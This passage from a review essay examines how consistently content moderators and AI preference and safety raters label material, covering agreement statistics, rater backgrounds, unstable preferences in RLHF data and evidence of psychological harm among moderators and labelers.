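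Kappa was 0.52 when the labelers applied the rules and 0.37 when they gave their own opinion, but raw agreement differed much less. Labelers found a violation in 40.6% of their judgments and personally favoured removal in 28.8%. Given those shares, the kappa values correspond to two labelers agreeing on about 77% of posts under the rules and 74% without them. Kappa discounts the agreement expected by chance, which was higher for personal opinions because labelers wanted to keep most of the posts.

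The votes on individual posts suggest that the rules did help somewhat. Under the rules, 15% of posts split the ten labelers 4–6, 5–5 or 6–4. When the labelers gave their own opinions, 22% of posts split them that closely, even though opinion leaned more heavily to one side overall. Near-even splits were thus about a third less common under the rules, but two labelers still disagreed on almost a quarter of posts on average.

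The size of the effect is uncertain for two reasons. Magdy and colleagues mixed in 50 test posts with obvious answers and excluded labelers who got fewer than 80% right, which probably raised agreement under the rules. But the labelers gave their opinions immediately after checking the rules, which may have drawn those opinions towards the rules and made the difference look smaller.

The r/ChangeMyView study also tested written rules. Koshy and colleagues asked 798 users what they would do with reported comments and what they thought the moderators would do. They then showed the users the subreddit's rules and asked which comments broke them. For the rule that a direct reply must challenge the original opinion, users had predicted that moderators would remove 39% of reported comments, but moderators had removed 80%. After reading the rules, users marked far more comments as violations, closer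 to the moderators' removal rate. But their judgments of individual comments matched the moderators' decisions only slightly better, and the improvement was not statistically significant.

A shared rule can also lead labelers to agree more with one another while they still often disagree with the company that wrote it. Facebook had removed all 448 Arabic posts, yet 59% of the labelers' judgments under its rules found no violation. The labelers often agreed with Facebook about hate speech against religious or national groups but mostly disagreed about posts supporting Palestinian armed groups. One deleted post was a prayer for God to have mercy on Sheikh Ahmed Yassin, the founder of Hamas, and none of the ten labelers personally wanted it removed. The summary of the rules they used banned praise for groups engaged in terrorism but named no groups. A Facebook moderator with the company's list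 of designated organisations and its broad internal definition of praise could easily have reached the opposite answer.

### Separating the causes

To find out why moderators disagree, researchers have to change one condition and hold the others constant. Magdy and colleagues did this by varying whether there was a rule. Other causes are harder to separate in the existing studies.

Vague terms are a likely cause of disagreement. In the Reddit logs, trolling was the stated reason in almost 10% of disputed cases and 5% of undisputed ones, while formatting violations were more common among the undisputed cases. Moderators have to judge intent to identify trolling, but they can easily check a formatting rule such as a limit on title length. They left usable reasons for only about 594,000 of 3.7 million comments, so this pattern may not hold for the rest. During a trial of *Venire*, a moderator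 could not tell from the wording of r/ChangeMyView's ban on rudeness whether calling someone a Marxist was an insult or a description of their politics.

Missing context has similar effects. Alipour and colleagues found that a comment's text predicted the final decision less well when human moderators had disagreed about the comment. The information that decided the case may have been elsewhere in the conversation, or there may have been no settled answer. Showing the same moderators the same comments with and without the conversation would help distinguish these explanations. Barnoy (2026), in *Hybrid Moderation in Practice*, cites earlier work in which conversational context made hate speech labels more consistent. But missing context can't explain all disagreement, because the r/ChangeMyView moderators rarely asked for more context and still disagreed.

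Exceptions lead moderators to disagree about what to do even when they agree that someone broke a rule. On r/ChangeMyView, users award a "delta" to anyone who changes their mind, and one rule forbids misusing it. Moderators usually warn people about this before removing anything, and one said there was little reason to remove such comments at all. If one moderator removed a comment and another only gave a warning, a study that records only removals would count this as inconsistency in reading the rule.

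A rule change can make two correct decisions look inconsistent. Magdy and colleagues recount that Facebook used to ban posts containing the Arabic word "shahid", usually translated as "martyr", and lifted the blanket ban in 2024. A moderator who removed such a post before the change and one who approved it afterwards could both have been right. Researchers can avoid this problem by having everyone label under the same version of the rules, as in the surveys of Reddit moderators. Rule changes could still affect a comparison with older decisions, although r/ChangeMyView's rules had been stable for years.

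The effect of language and culture is still hard to separate from other causes. All the labelers in the Arabic study came from Arab countries, so their disagreements with one another show how much people differ even within a broadly shared culture. Their disagreement with Facebook might reflect culture, the company's internal guidelines or mistakes by its software. To isolate culture, researchers would need to give the same posts and full guidelines to groups from different backgrounds who all read the language well.

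### The same moderator on another day

A moderator may also decide the same case differently on different days. Researchers can measure this with a test–retest study, in which people judge the same items again after enough time to forget their first answers.

The result would help to explain disagreements between moderators. Suppose, as an invented example, that the moderators in the science community had contradicted their own earlier decisions on 10% of comments. Two moderators with identical views would then also disagree on about 10%, simply because each wavers. The observed disagreement was 23%, so the pair would need settled, opposing views on about 16% of comments to account for the rest. Settled differences are more troublesome than wavering, which is only random error, because they make the decision depend on whom the company hired.

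Of the studies of moderators described here, only the r/ChangeMyView survey deliberately gave people cases they had already decided. Each of the four moderators received five such comments, or 20 in all, which is too few for a reliable estimate. If moderators had changed their minds on three of the 20, the true rate could plausibly be between 3% and 38%. The Reddit log study leaves out moderators who reversed themselves, because it counts a case as disputed only when two different moderators are involved. Someone might be able to count those reversals from the logs.

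Platforms sometimes accidentally have a moderator judge the same content twice, as in the Somaliland case, where one moderator handled appeals against their own removals. But moderators who recognise a case, or want to defend their earlier decision, will look more consistent than they are. A proper retest would mix old cases into the ordinary queue without marking them, much as vendors already do with gold questions.

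### From volunteers to contractors

Volunteer moderators often help to write the rules, know their community well and choose which cases to take. Contractors for large platforms work through assigned queues under company guidelines, with formal training and regular audits. The shared guidelines, training and audits could make contractors agree with one another more often than volunteers do, especially where the guidelines tell them not to infer intent, though fatigue, speed targets and unfamiliar local disputes could have the opposite effect.

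Most of the surveys also used unusually difficult posts. Suppose two moderators disagree on 25% of contested posts and 2% of straightforward ones. If one post in ten is contested, they will disagree on 4.3% of posts overall, but a researcher who studied only the contested posts would report 25%. The overestimate may be smaller for professional moderators, whose queues already contain many hard cases.

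Platforms could largely determine how often their moderators agree from the double reviews and appeal decisions they already hold, but outside researchers rarely get these records. Barnoy obtained professional moderators' decisions from a US-based publisher's comment section and compared them with the judgments of 863 users. The users would have published about two-thirds of the uncivil comments they saw, and they differed from the professionals especially over hate speech. But the data included only the professionals' final decision on each comment, so Barnoy could not compare one professional with another.

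## Studies of agreement on preference and safety labels

Outside researchers can compare the judgments of AI raters more easily than those of professional moderators, because several public datasets record each rater's choices. Raters agree almost perfectly on some tasks, and on others little more often than they would by guessing at random.

### Agreement rates, old and new

In 2022, OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF, reported that its raters agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons. The same year, Anthropic instead measured how often raters agreed with its own researchers, and reported 63% for the conversations it used to train a "helpful and harmless" assistant. In *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), 50 new people judged pairs from the Anthropic dataset and matched its published labels only 56% of the time.

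Two people choosing between two answers by coin toss would agree half the time. If chance agreement is 50%, 73% agreement corresponds to a kappa of about 0.46, 63% to 0.26 and 56% to 0.12.

The agreement expected by chance depends on the number of options. For *SocialArena* (2026), three raters each chose among four labels for every pair of answers. All three agreed on 39% of pairs, two of the three agreed on 53%, and all three differed on 8%. Two raters picked at random would therefore agree 57% of the time, less than Anthropic's 63%. But people guessing among four labels would agree only 25% of the time, so kappa is about 0.42, well above Anthropic's. This kappa may still be too high, because it assumes that guessers would use all four labels equally often.

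Kappa can fall to zero when nearly every item gets the same label. In a check for *PairPref* (2026), kappa was zero even though one person accepted all 200 pairs reviewed and another accepted 199.

*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.967 between nine people who rated 300 AI answers. Correlation measures whether raters' scores rise and fall together, so it can be perfect even if one rater always scores two points lower than another. The paper also reports near-perfect absolute agreement, but that figure is for the average of all nine raters' scores, which is steadier than any one rater's.

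Agreement can change greatly with the task, even within a single study. In *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), people compared answers to coding questions from the point of view of an assigned user. They agreed 94% of the time on the original questions and 40% of the time on longer versions that added the user's requirements. Each figure comes from only a few dozen comparisons, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

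### Three psychiatrists and one rubric

*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) tested the expectation that experts with a detailed guideline agree with each other more than hired members of the public do. The study used three certified psychiatrists and 360 AI answers to people describing mental health problems.

The researchers wrote the prompts themselves. The prompts covered conditions from suicidal thoughts and psychosis to ADHD, and varied in how severe the symptoms were and how openly the user described them. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each answered 90 prompts. The psychiatrists first spent 90 minutes together going through the rubric, rating practice answers and discussing their differences. Each then rated every answer alone, without knowing which model had written it.

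The psychiatrists rated each answer on eight five-point scales, with a written description of every point. Two scales covered the severity and likelihood of harm. The others covered correctness, relevance, active listening, empathy, practical next steps, and "boundaries", meaning how clearly the answer conveyed the limits of an AI. The psychiatrists gave 8,640 ratings in total, and the researchers then interviewed each of them for up to an hour.

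Their main statistic, the intraclass correlation, is roughly the share of variation in ratings that comes from real differences between answers. By convention, anything under 0.40 is poor. The eight scales ranged from 0.087 for boundaries to 0.295 for active listening. Averaging the three psychiatrists' scores raised the range to 0.22–0.56, which is fair at best.

On boundaries, psychiatrist C gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 answers, including 163 of the 170 that psychiatrist A gave a 4. C said in the interview that an answer earned a high grade only if it explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. A was satisfied if the answer suggested professional help and did not pose as therapy.

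In interviews, the psychiatrists described three approaches. A asked first whether an answer could hurt someone, and gave the highest average score (4.19). B (3.76) worried about whether the user would seek help, and counted a safe but cold answer as a failure. C (3.64) stressed cultural context, since a chatbot has no way to determine who is reading or what help they can reach. Jafari and colleagues conclude that the psychiatrists disagreed on principle, and that more calibration would only have pushed someone to abandon a defensible clinical philosophy.

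The case is strong for boundaries, where C's ratings closely match the standard C described. But one line in the rubric saying whether an explicit reminder was required could have removed much of that disagreement. The psychiatrists could have applied the rule in the same way even if they disputed it.

The evidence on harm is harder to interpret because Jafari and colleagues first describe 5 as the best score on every scale, then say that higher scores on the harm scales meant more harm. C averaged above 4.7 on both harm scales. If higher scores meant more harm, C thought the answers extremely dangerous, which fits the description of C as a demanding critic. If 5 was the best score, C thought them almost harmless and mainly objected to missing disclaimers. Scores this close to one end of the scale also lower the intraclass correlation, because they vary little between answers.

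The paper reports the most disagreement over suicide and self-harm, but in its breakdown disagreement was marginally higher for answers that might reinforce hallucinations. The gap between suicide and ADHD, the category with the least disagreement, was statistically significant but only about a seventh of a point on the five-point scale.

The study used three psychiatrists, all trained in the United States, so it can't separate the influence of a clinical school from one person's habits. Each psychiatrist rated every answer once, so it also can't show whether they would have agreed with themselves. The results apply more directly to safety labels than to preference labels, because a psychiatrist who marks everything a point lower will fail more answers under a fixed cut-off but will still prefer the same answer in a pair.

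### Rater background and beliefs

Larger groups of raters can show whether disagreement is related to their backgrounds. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) used conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. In one part, 173 raters in India and the United States judged 990 conversations, with 60 to 70 ratings for each. In the other, 123 American raters, recruited to balance age groups and ethnicities, each judged all 350 conversations. The raters answered questions about harm, bias, misinformation, political content and breaches of policy.

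The researchers excluded 19 of the 123 raters for poor work, such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. That left 104 judgments per conversation, compared with three to five in most datasets. Even so, Aroyo and colleagues found that the ethnic group with the most internal agreement was Latino raters by one measure and white raters by two others.

Later analyses of the DICES ratings found a more complicated link with raters' backgrounds. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023) reports that ethnicity mattered only in combination with other factors, such as gender or the severity of the harm. South Asian women were more likely than white raters to call a conversation unsafe, and East Asian women were less likely. But a statistical model with these combinations predicted the ratings about as well as one without them. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement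 with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) puts overall agreement at 0.24 on a chance-corrected scale and finds that demographics predicted the ratings only weakly. DIVE, a similar project on AI-generated images in *Whose View of Safety?* (2025), collected almost 32,000 responses from raters in 30 demographic groups and also found agreement of 0.24. Background therefore seems to shift the average rating somewhat but leave most disagreement between individuals unexplained.

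Raters' beliefs may affect their labels more than their demographic categories do. In *Annotators with Attitudes* (2022), Maarten Sap and colleagues asked people about their views as well as their identities before they rated posts for toxicity. More conservative raters, and those who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs, were less likely to rate anti-Black posts as toxic and more likely to rate posts in African American English as toxic. One part of the study had 641 raters but only 15 posts, as Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) note in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*. The results are good evidence about those posts, but weaker evidence of how often beliefs would change labels across a whole dataset.

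In *Are we chasing ghosts?*, Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos (2026) reanalysed 626 posts from Sap and colleagues' data alongside DICES and another toxicity dataset. Gender and race consistently accounted for some of the polarised ratings, but on some posts opinion stayed polarised no matter how the researchers grouped the raters. They found no such cases in DICES, probably because each item had many more raters. They tested for any group of three or more people whose ratings were not polarised, and such a group nearly always exists among 100 raters but may not among five or six. They estimate that 20 raters per item are usually enough to attribute polarisation to groups reliably.

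For PRISM, a 2024 dataset by Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues, about 1,500 people from 75 countries held conversations with 21 models and scored the answers from 1 to 100. Participants wrote their own prompts, so two people seldom scored the same answer, and researchers can't calculate an ordinary agreement rate from the dataset. A person in Chile might score a model lower than a person in Kenya does because the two value different things or because the person in Chile asked harder questions.

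*Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026) points out that the PRISM study compared conversation topics across locations but did not compare safety ratings. Only one of the studies it reviews used multilevel regression, which can separate the effect of culture from other differences between raters, and none accounted for all the standard demographic attributes. So PRISM shows that people in many countries can supply preference data, but not how much national culture changes what they consider safe.

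### Four causes of the same split

If two raters choose answer A and two choose answer B, the labels look the same whether someone made a mistake, the guideline was unclear, the raters hold different values, or some of them had no settled preference. Most of the examples below use real pairs from preference datasets, but the causes assigned to them are illustrative.

- **A slip.** A user asks why Lucifer is called the morning star. Answer A connects the name with Venus, which shines brightly before sunrise. Answer B says that Lucifer is a planet. A rater who skims both and picks B because it sounds precise has made a mistake, and would probably admit it if someone pointed it out.

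- **An unclear guideline.** A user designing a video game about overthrowing the US government asks for ideas. Answer A refuses, and answer B discusses the game. If the guideline forbids help with attacking a government but doesn't mention fiction, two careful raters can choose differently. A sentence about fiction would settle the label.

- **A difference of values.** A user asks about acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet. Answer A says there are none, and answer B lists some. Raters who understand both answers perfectly may still disagree about how people should treat animals, and would choose the same way next month.

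- **No settled preference.** A user types "Hello". Answer A is "Hi there! How can I help you today?" and answer B is "Hello! What can I do for you?" The rater has to click something, and might click the other one tomorrow.

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), the source of the game and pet examples, tried to estimate how common different causes of disagreement are. It examined two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, in which several raters compared each pair of answers. Raters disagreed about which answer was better in 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. Weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that penalises large differences more than small ones, was 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2.

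Zhang and colleagues then read samples of the disputed pairs and noted possible causes, often more than one per pair. They noted differences in length in 38% of disputes in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2, and factual or other errors in 14% and 24%. They conclude that most disagreement comes from raters' individual tastes rather than their mistakes.

The researchers inferred the causes of disagreement from the answers, without asking the raters. When three of the researchers classified the same disagreements, their agreement with each other, measured by kappa, was just under 0.6. A difference in length between two answers doesn't show that the raters held firm views about length. There is better evidence of firm views in the 11% of all pairs in MultiPref and 15% in HelpSteer2 where raters on both sides called their choice significantly better. Those raters were probably not indifferent, although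 a slip or an unclear prompt could still have caused the disagreement.

In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) look for the causes of disagreement in each rater's full set of labels. Software marks which of 483 concepts, such as ammunition, appear in each text. A simple model then learns which concepts lead each rater to answer "unsafe". In tests on AI judges, the method predicted more than 80% of labels. It can show that one rater reacts to the user's question while another judges only the chatbot's reply, which suggests that someone misread the instructions. It can't always distinguish a rater who misread the instructions from one who disagrees with them, since both can produce the same labels. Oesterling and colleagues acknowledge that unclear wording and conflicting values often overlap, because clarifying the wording requires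 a value judgment.

### Whether there is a preference to record

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, focus on the fourth cause. RLHF assumes that a rater has a preference, that the task captures it, and that combining many raters' labels recovers something meaningful. Researchers have debated the third assumption at length, but Ghafouri and colleagues say that the first two need testing before anyone decides how to combine the labels.

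Ghafouri and colleagues begin with survey research. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people asked the same political question at different times gave almost unrelated answers, apparently because they had no opinion but supplied one when asked. Later psychologists found that people often build a preference on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. For example, a medical treatment appeals to people more when it is described as having a "90% survival rate" than a "10% mortality rate". Ghafouri and colleagues expect raters to do the same when they judge unfamiliar or value-laden answers, but accept that many raters have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better.

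The researchers found 44 cases in PRISM where one person had scored the same answer from the same model to the same prompt more than once, with scores at least 15 points apart. One person had scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps seeing it as balanced the first time and evasive the second. The researchers classified 25 of the cases as showing no preference, 14 as preferences built on the spot, four as confusion about the task and one as a real but unformed view.

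The researchers also used PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were. On pairs of prompts they considered equivalent, 17% of paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One rater gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version. Less consistent raters judged prompts about 13 points less harmful on average, and removing their ratings reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

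Neither of the two inconsistency rates reported for PRISM is a usable estimate of how often people contradict themselves. The main rate is 20%, from 136 of 683 closely matched pairs that received inconsistent scores. But the appendix shows that only 65 of the 136 involved the same answer. In the other 71, a person gave different scores to different answers, which may simply be a preference. The appendix also gives a rate of 55% from a much larger set of pairs. That set probably contains many more comparisons between different answers, because PRISM participants saw several models' answers to one prompt.

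The 44 stricter cases avoid this problem, but the researchers picked them because they were inconsistent and classified them by interpretation. All 25 cases of "no preference" involved greetings, similar pleasantries or factual questions, and none of the four value-laden cases was classified that way. So the clearest evidence for absent preferences comes from exchanges where a wrong label does little damage, while the paper is mainly concerned with moral and political judgments.

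The PluriHarms results also have other possible explanations. One researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and the raters as a group scored the first reactor prompt 15 points higher than the second, so they may have seen a real difference between the two. The 18.6% figure relies on a measure of inconsistency that compares how much a person's scores vary within a theme with how much they vary across random prompts, so a rater who carefully separates mild from severe examples of the same theme could look inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing such raters would produce a better model.

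A small retest reported in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) gives more direct evidence. Ten people compared the same pairs of answers again after three days, without seeing their first choices. They preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons, and slight preferences were the least stable. The other 32% may include changes to or from "about the same" as well as reversals.

A rate of 68% is low enough to affect how the older figures should be interpreted. If every rater picks their preferred answer 80% of the time and the other answer 20% of the time, the same rater's choices on two days will match in 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%, of cases. Two raters with identical preferences will also agree 68% of the time. The 63% to 73% agreement in the early RLHF papers could therefore arise even if raters had the same values. However, the tasks were different, and ten people is a very small sample.

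Wu offers more dramatic evidence of unstable preferences. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of answers. For four of the pairs, the next page showed the answer they had rejected as if they had chosen it, and asked them to justify the choice. They failed to report 91% of the 200 swaps. One person chose the correct explanation of the morning star, then praised the wrong one as specific and accurate. This is a good reason to distrust explanations that raters give afterwards, including, to some extent, those in the psychiatrists' interviews. It is weaker evidence against the labels themselves, because the swap came after the choice and the other answer was no longer on the screen. Participants may have made a sensible choice between two unfamiliar texts and then forgotten what the texts said.

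Average preferences can also be stable even when individual raters waver. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), people compared ways of placing advertisements in chatbot answers. When their ratings were repeatedly split into random halves, both halves showed almost the same overall preferences, with a reliability of about 0.97. This is evidence against the claim that preference labels are generally meaningless, but it doesn't show that raters considered their choices carefully, since a shared first impression would also be reproducible.

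Another hypothesis, proposed in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), is that people have preferences but their condition at the time of labeling shifts the labels. The available datasets can't settle this because they typically record the prompt, the answers and the choice, but not the rater's state.

### When disagreement is a fault

Moderators apply the platform's rule, so when two of them disagree about a post, someone made a mistake or the rule is faulty. But raters are often asked which answer they prefer, and two raters can disagree about that without either being wrong.

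Röttger and colleagues showed that agreement depends heavily on the instructions labelers receive. They divided 60 people into three groups of 20 to label the same 200 tweets. The first group said whether they personally found each tweet hateful, and agreed 74% of the time, with a kappa of 0.20. The second applied detailed guidelines and agreed 94% of the time, with a kappa of 0.78. The third got only a short definition of hate speech and agreed no more than the first. The kappas are comparable because chance agreement comes to around 70% in all three groups.

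Rules had a far smaller effect in the study of Arabic posts, perhaps because those labelers had only a summary of Facebook's rules. Detailed guidelines seem to help most when they anticipate the cases labelers will meet. They also make everyone apply the same judgment, even if it is a bad one. Röttger and colleagues advise researchers to choose openly between collecting opinions and applying a rule, because labels that mix the two are not good for either purpose.

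The moderator's standard fits safety labels that a developer uses to enforce its own policy. If the policy bans instructions for making a weapon, the developer needs raters to recognise such instructions whether or not they agree with the ban. The standard also fits labels for factual accuracy or working code.

Disagreement is more likely to be informative when raters choose between two poems, or between answers that differ in length or tone, because these labels reflect users' tastes. A guideline that required raters to prefer the shorter answer would raise agreement by discarding what the developer wanted to learn. How much of that information remains after training depends on how the developer combines the labels.

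Many of the hardest labels call for both approaches at different stages. Psychiatrists, patients and the public may reasonably differ on whether a chatbot must remind a distressed user that it is an AI, and their disagreement should inform the developer's policy. Once the developer has written the rule, a rater who ignores it is making an error, as a moderator would be. DICES asked about breaches of policy as well as about harm and bias in one task, so a low overall agreement score can't show which kind of question raters disagreed about.

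Moderation is more like this than the contrast suggests. The Arab labelers who disputed many of Facebook's removals also provided information about its rules. A platform will miss that information if it treats every such dispute as a moderator's error.

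## Surveys, diagnoses and trials on psychological harm

Moderators and safety labelers have to view material to judge it, and some of it shows torture, suicide or the abuse of children. Long exposure may lead to post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), whose symptoms include unwanted memories, avoidance of reminders, low mood and constant alertness. *I've Seen Enough* (Gauthier, Ali and colleagues, 2025) points out that the American manual of psychiatric diagnosis accepts repeated exposure to the details of traumatic events as a possible cause of PTSD. Exposure through a screen counts only when it is part of someone's work, so the same video could count towards a diagnosis for a moderator but not for a user who came across it at home.

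Surveys consistently find more distress among moderators than in the general population. It is less clear how much of that distress the work causes, and almost nobody has tested whether distress makes people's labels worse.

### How common distress is among moderators

Spence and DeMarco (2025), in *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*, surveyed moderators at an international company that serves the entertainment industry, and 160 of about 200 replied. They completed the CORE-10, a ten-question measure of general psychological distress scored from 0 to 40. In the moderators' results, 24% scored in the moderate-to-severe range, and 34% scored 13 or more, a level associated with clinical depression. The average was 10.7, compared with 4.7 in a study of the general population.

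An earlier survey by Spence and colleagues found higher rates, with 35% in the moderate-to-severe range and 48% at 13 or above. It was anonymous and online, so nobody knows how many moderators saw the invitation and ignored it. People whose work had traumatised them may have been keener to answer, and some respondents may never have been moderators. The company survey largely avoids these problems. Its rate of moderate-to-severe distress would be about 20% if none of the 40 or so people who didn't reply were that distressed, and about 40% if all of them were. But the company survey left out anyone who had already quit, and its average respondent had been in the role for less than two years.

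Distress was worst among the 29% who were exposed daily to content they found distressing. They scored about 4.5 points higher than those exposed weekly or monthly, and 4.7 points higher than those exposed less often. Spence and DeMarco call this a dose–response effect, meaning that harm rises with exposure. The two less exposed groups differed by only about 0.2 points, though, so the pattern looks more like a gap between daily and less frequent exposure. Causation could also run partly the other way, because someone who is already unwell may find more of the same queue distressing. However, half of the 89 people who had moved to moderation from customer support said their wellbeing had improved.

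Gauthier and colleagues used questionnaires for particular disorders. Their larger sample was 166 moderators recruited through contractors in India, Colombia, Mexico and the Philippines. These moderators spent an average of three hours a day on potentially distressing material. 26% scored above the cutoff for probable PTSD and 48% above the cutoff for depression. The paper also reports a PTSD rate of 48%, but only among the 90 people who reported a qualifying traumatic event.

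The researchers compare these rates with international estimates for the general population, which reach about 8% for PTSD and 10% for depression. Those estimates come from diagnostic interviews. A questionnaire cutoff usually includes many people whom an interviewer would not diagnose, so the comparison exaggerates the gap.

The second sample had 19 moderators in the Seattle area and a comparison group of 26 people who did technical support or ordinary data labeling. Five of the moderators scored above the PTSD cutoff on the questionnaire, but trained interviewers found current PTSD in only one moderator and in nobody from the comparison group. One case in 19 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from almost zero to 26%, so the interviews don't refute the questionnaire, but they do show why a score above a cutoff shouldn't be reported as a diagnosis.

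The other comparisons between the two groups are mixed. The questionnaires showed no significant difference in PTSD or depression. Interviewers rated the moderators' PTSD symptoms as clearly more severe, but they were still mild, averaging 5.6 out of 80. Moderators reported more physical symptoms, such as headaches and stomach trouble, while hazardous drinking was more common in the comparison group (38% against 11%). Gauthier and colleagues also describe moderators as eight times more likely to have a current mood disorder, but this is based on three moderators who had one, compared with nobody in the other group. Chance alone would produce that split about 7% of the time, according to an exact test.

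Eleven of the 19 Seattle moderators had suffered major depression at some point in their lives, compared with 7 of 26 people in the other group. The job may have caused some of this, or people with a history of depression may have been more likely to take it. The study didn't assess either group before they started work, so it can't separate the two explanations. *Wellbeing-Centered UX* (2025) also notes that few long-term studies of moderators exist, and turns instead to research on emergency dispatchers, journalists and social workers.

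Hours spent on distressing content did not predict symptoms in either of Gauthier and colleagues' samples. Most of the moderators spent about four hours a day or less on it, perhaps because their employers had set limits, and such a narrow range makes an effect hard to detect. Habitual negative thoughts were the strongest predictor, and they also predicted symptoms three months later. But thoughts such as "I am a failure" are a common feature of depression, so the measures of negative thoughts and symptoms may partly overlap.

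### Diagnoses and court cases

The most alarming figures come from a lawsuit in Kenya. In December 2024 The Guardian reported on medical evidence filed in Nairobi by former Facebook moderators who had sued Meta and its contractor Samasource Kenya, known as Sama. Of the 185 claimants, 144 volunteered to be assessed by Ian Kanyanya, the head of mental health services at Kenyatta National Hospital. He diagnosed all 144 with PTSD, generalised anxiety disorder and major depression. In 81% of them the PTSD symptoms were severe or extremely severe, mostly at least a year after they had left the job.

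A rate of 100% can't be applied to moderators in general. People join a lawsuit over psychological injury because they believe they were injured, and those who expect a diagnosis have more reason to volunteer for an assessment. The claimants' side also commissioned the evidence. The sample can still provide a minimum. If the diagnoses are sound, at least 144 people who moderated for one contractor at one site became seriously ill, which is too many to dismiss as a few unusually fragile employees. The sample can also show how severe and lasting the symptoms can be, which the surveys are poorly suited to do because they mostly reach people who are still well enough to work.

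In the United States, Facebook agreed in May 2020 to pay $52 million to settle a class action by current and former moderators. Newton reported that the settlement covered 11,250 people, each of whom would receive at least $1,000, and that lawyers in the case thought as many as half might qualify for more because of conditions such as depression. The lawyers made this estimate before anyone had examined the moderators. A settlement ends a case without a court deciding whether the work caused the illness, and a company may settle to avoid the cost and publicity of a trial.

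A Spanish court did decide that question in January 2024, when it ruled that a Barcelona moderator's mental illness was due to work. The previous October, the newspaper La Vanguardia had reported that about a fifth of the staff at a Barcelona company moderating for Meta were on sick leave for psychological trauma. That figure is more useful than a count of claimants because it covers the whole workforce, though sick leave is not a diagnosis and there is no comparison group. *Secondary Trauma by Internet Content Moderation* (2024), by Martinez-Sadurni, Casanovas and colleagues at the city's Hospital del Mar, describes PTSD in one patient who moderated content. A single case can show that clinicians recognise the condition in a moderator, but not how common it is.

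Spence and DeMarco cite the Spanish ruling and the Facebook settlement to explain why companies may keep research on their moderators' health private. If so, the published surveys may not be representative of what employers know. A company that expects bad results also has good reason not to invite outside researchers.

### Harm among people who label for AI

There is much less evidence on AI labelers. In January 2023 TIME reported on workers in Kenya whom Sama had employed to label text for OpenAI, which wanted to train a classifier to detect toxic language. The passages described child sexual abuse, murder, torture and suicide in graphic detail. All four workers TIME interviewed said the job had scarred them mentally. Two years later, contractors sued the US data company Scale AI, alleging that they had developed PTSD and other conditions after writing disturbing prompts about violence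 and child abuse without proper psychological support. These accounts make it credible that text alone can do serious harm, and that people who write harmful prompts to test a model are at risk as well as those who read them, but they can't be used to estimate how common such harm is.

Google's AI laboratory DeepMind published a survey of raters' wellbeing in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021). The raters judged whether text written by language models was toxic. After about 100 labels, and then roughly every two hours and 45 minutes, the researchers used a short survey to ask whether the task affected the raters' wellbeing more or less than similar tasks without negative language. Based on each rater's most negative answer, 16 of the 53 raters (30%) said "much more", 17 (32%) "a bit more", 14 (26%) "the same" and 6 (11%) "less".

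Using each rater's most negative answer raises the figures, because a rater who felt much worse on one afternoon counts the same as one who felt much worse throughout. But the conditions were unusually gentle. DeepMind allowed at most 30% of the text to be material that a classifier had scored as probably toxic, paid raters by the hour, and let them switch to other tasks or refuse this one, which some did. Even so, 62% reported some extra strain, which suggests that unpleasant text commonly bothers raters. The survey can't show how many became ill, because it measured the effect on wellbeing with one question and no clinical scale.

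Many safety labelers work through crowdsourcing platforms, where the person who designs a task may never speak to those who do it. Qian, Shaw and colleagues (2026) interviewed 23 designers of such tasks for *Locating Risk*. The designers relied on their own assumptions about what would upset people and often learned of harm only through indirect signs after the work was finished. Many saw a trade-off between warning labelers about disturbing content and data quality, because if a warning leads the most sensitive people to decline, the remaining labelers may judge the content more leniently. But without a warning, some people will be hurt by material they would have avoided.

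The findings about trauma probably apply mainly to raters who label harmful material, and much less to those who compare ordinary answers about recipes or spreadsheets. In Gauthier and colleagues' comparison group of support staff and data labelers, 31% scored above the depression cutoff, but nobody had PTSD at interview. The group is small, and customer support can be stressful in its own way.

### Whether distress makes labels worse

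Distress could affect labels in several ways, not all of which lead to the same errors. Discussions of this work often make the reasonable but less specific assumption that distressed labelers make more mistakes.

Avoidance is a core symptom of PTSD. A moderator who dreads a video may watch the first few seconds, turn off the sound and decide on that basis. This would mostly add careless mistakes, but a moderator who removes whatever looks frightening to get past it would err toward removing too much.

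Numbing could have the opposite effect. Moderators in earlier research described becoming desensitised and detached, and a person who has seen hundreds of beatings may stop treating a mild one as a violation. Exposure might also change moderators' opinions. In a 2025 experiment on moderating hate speech, a participant who had read many hostile comments about some baseball players began to wonder whether the players had done something wrong.

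People with PTSD can also be constantly on guard for threats. A moderator in that state might see a weapon in a blurry photograph, or a threat in a joke, and remove too much.

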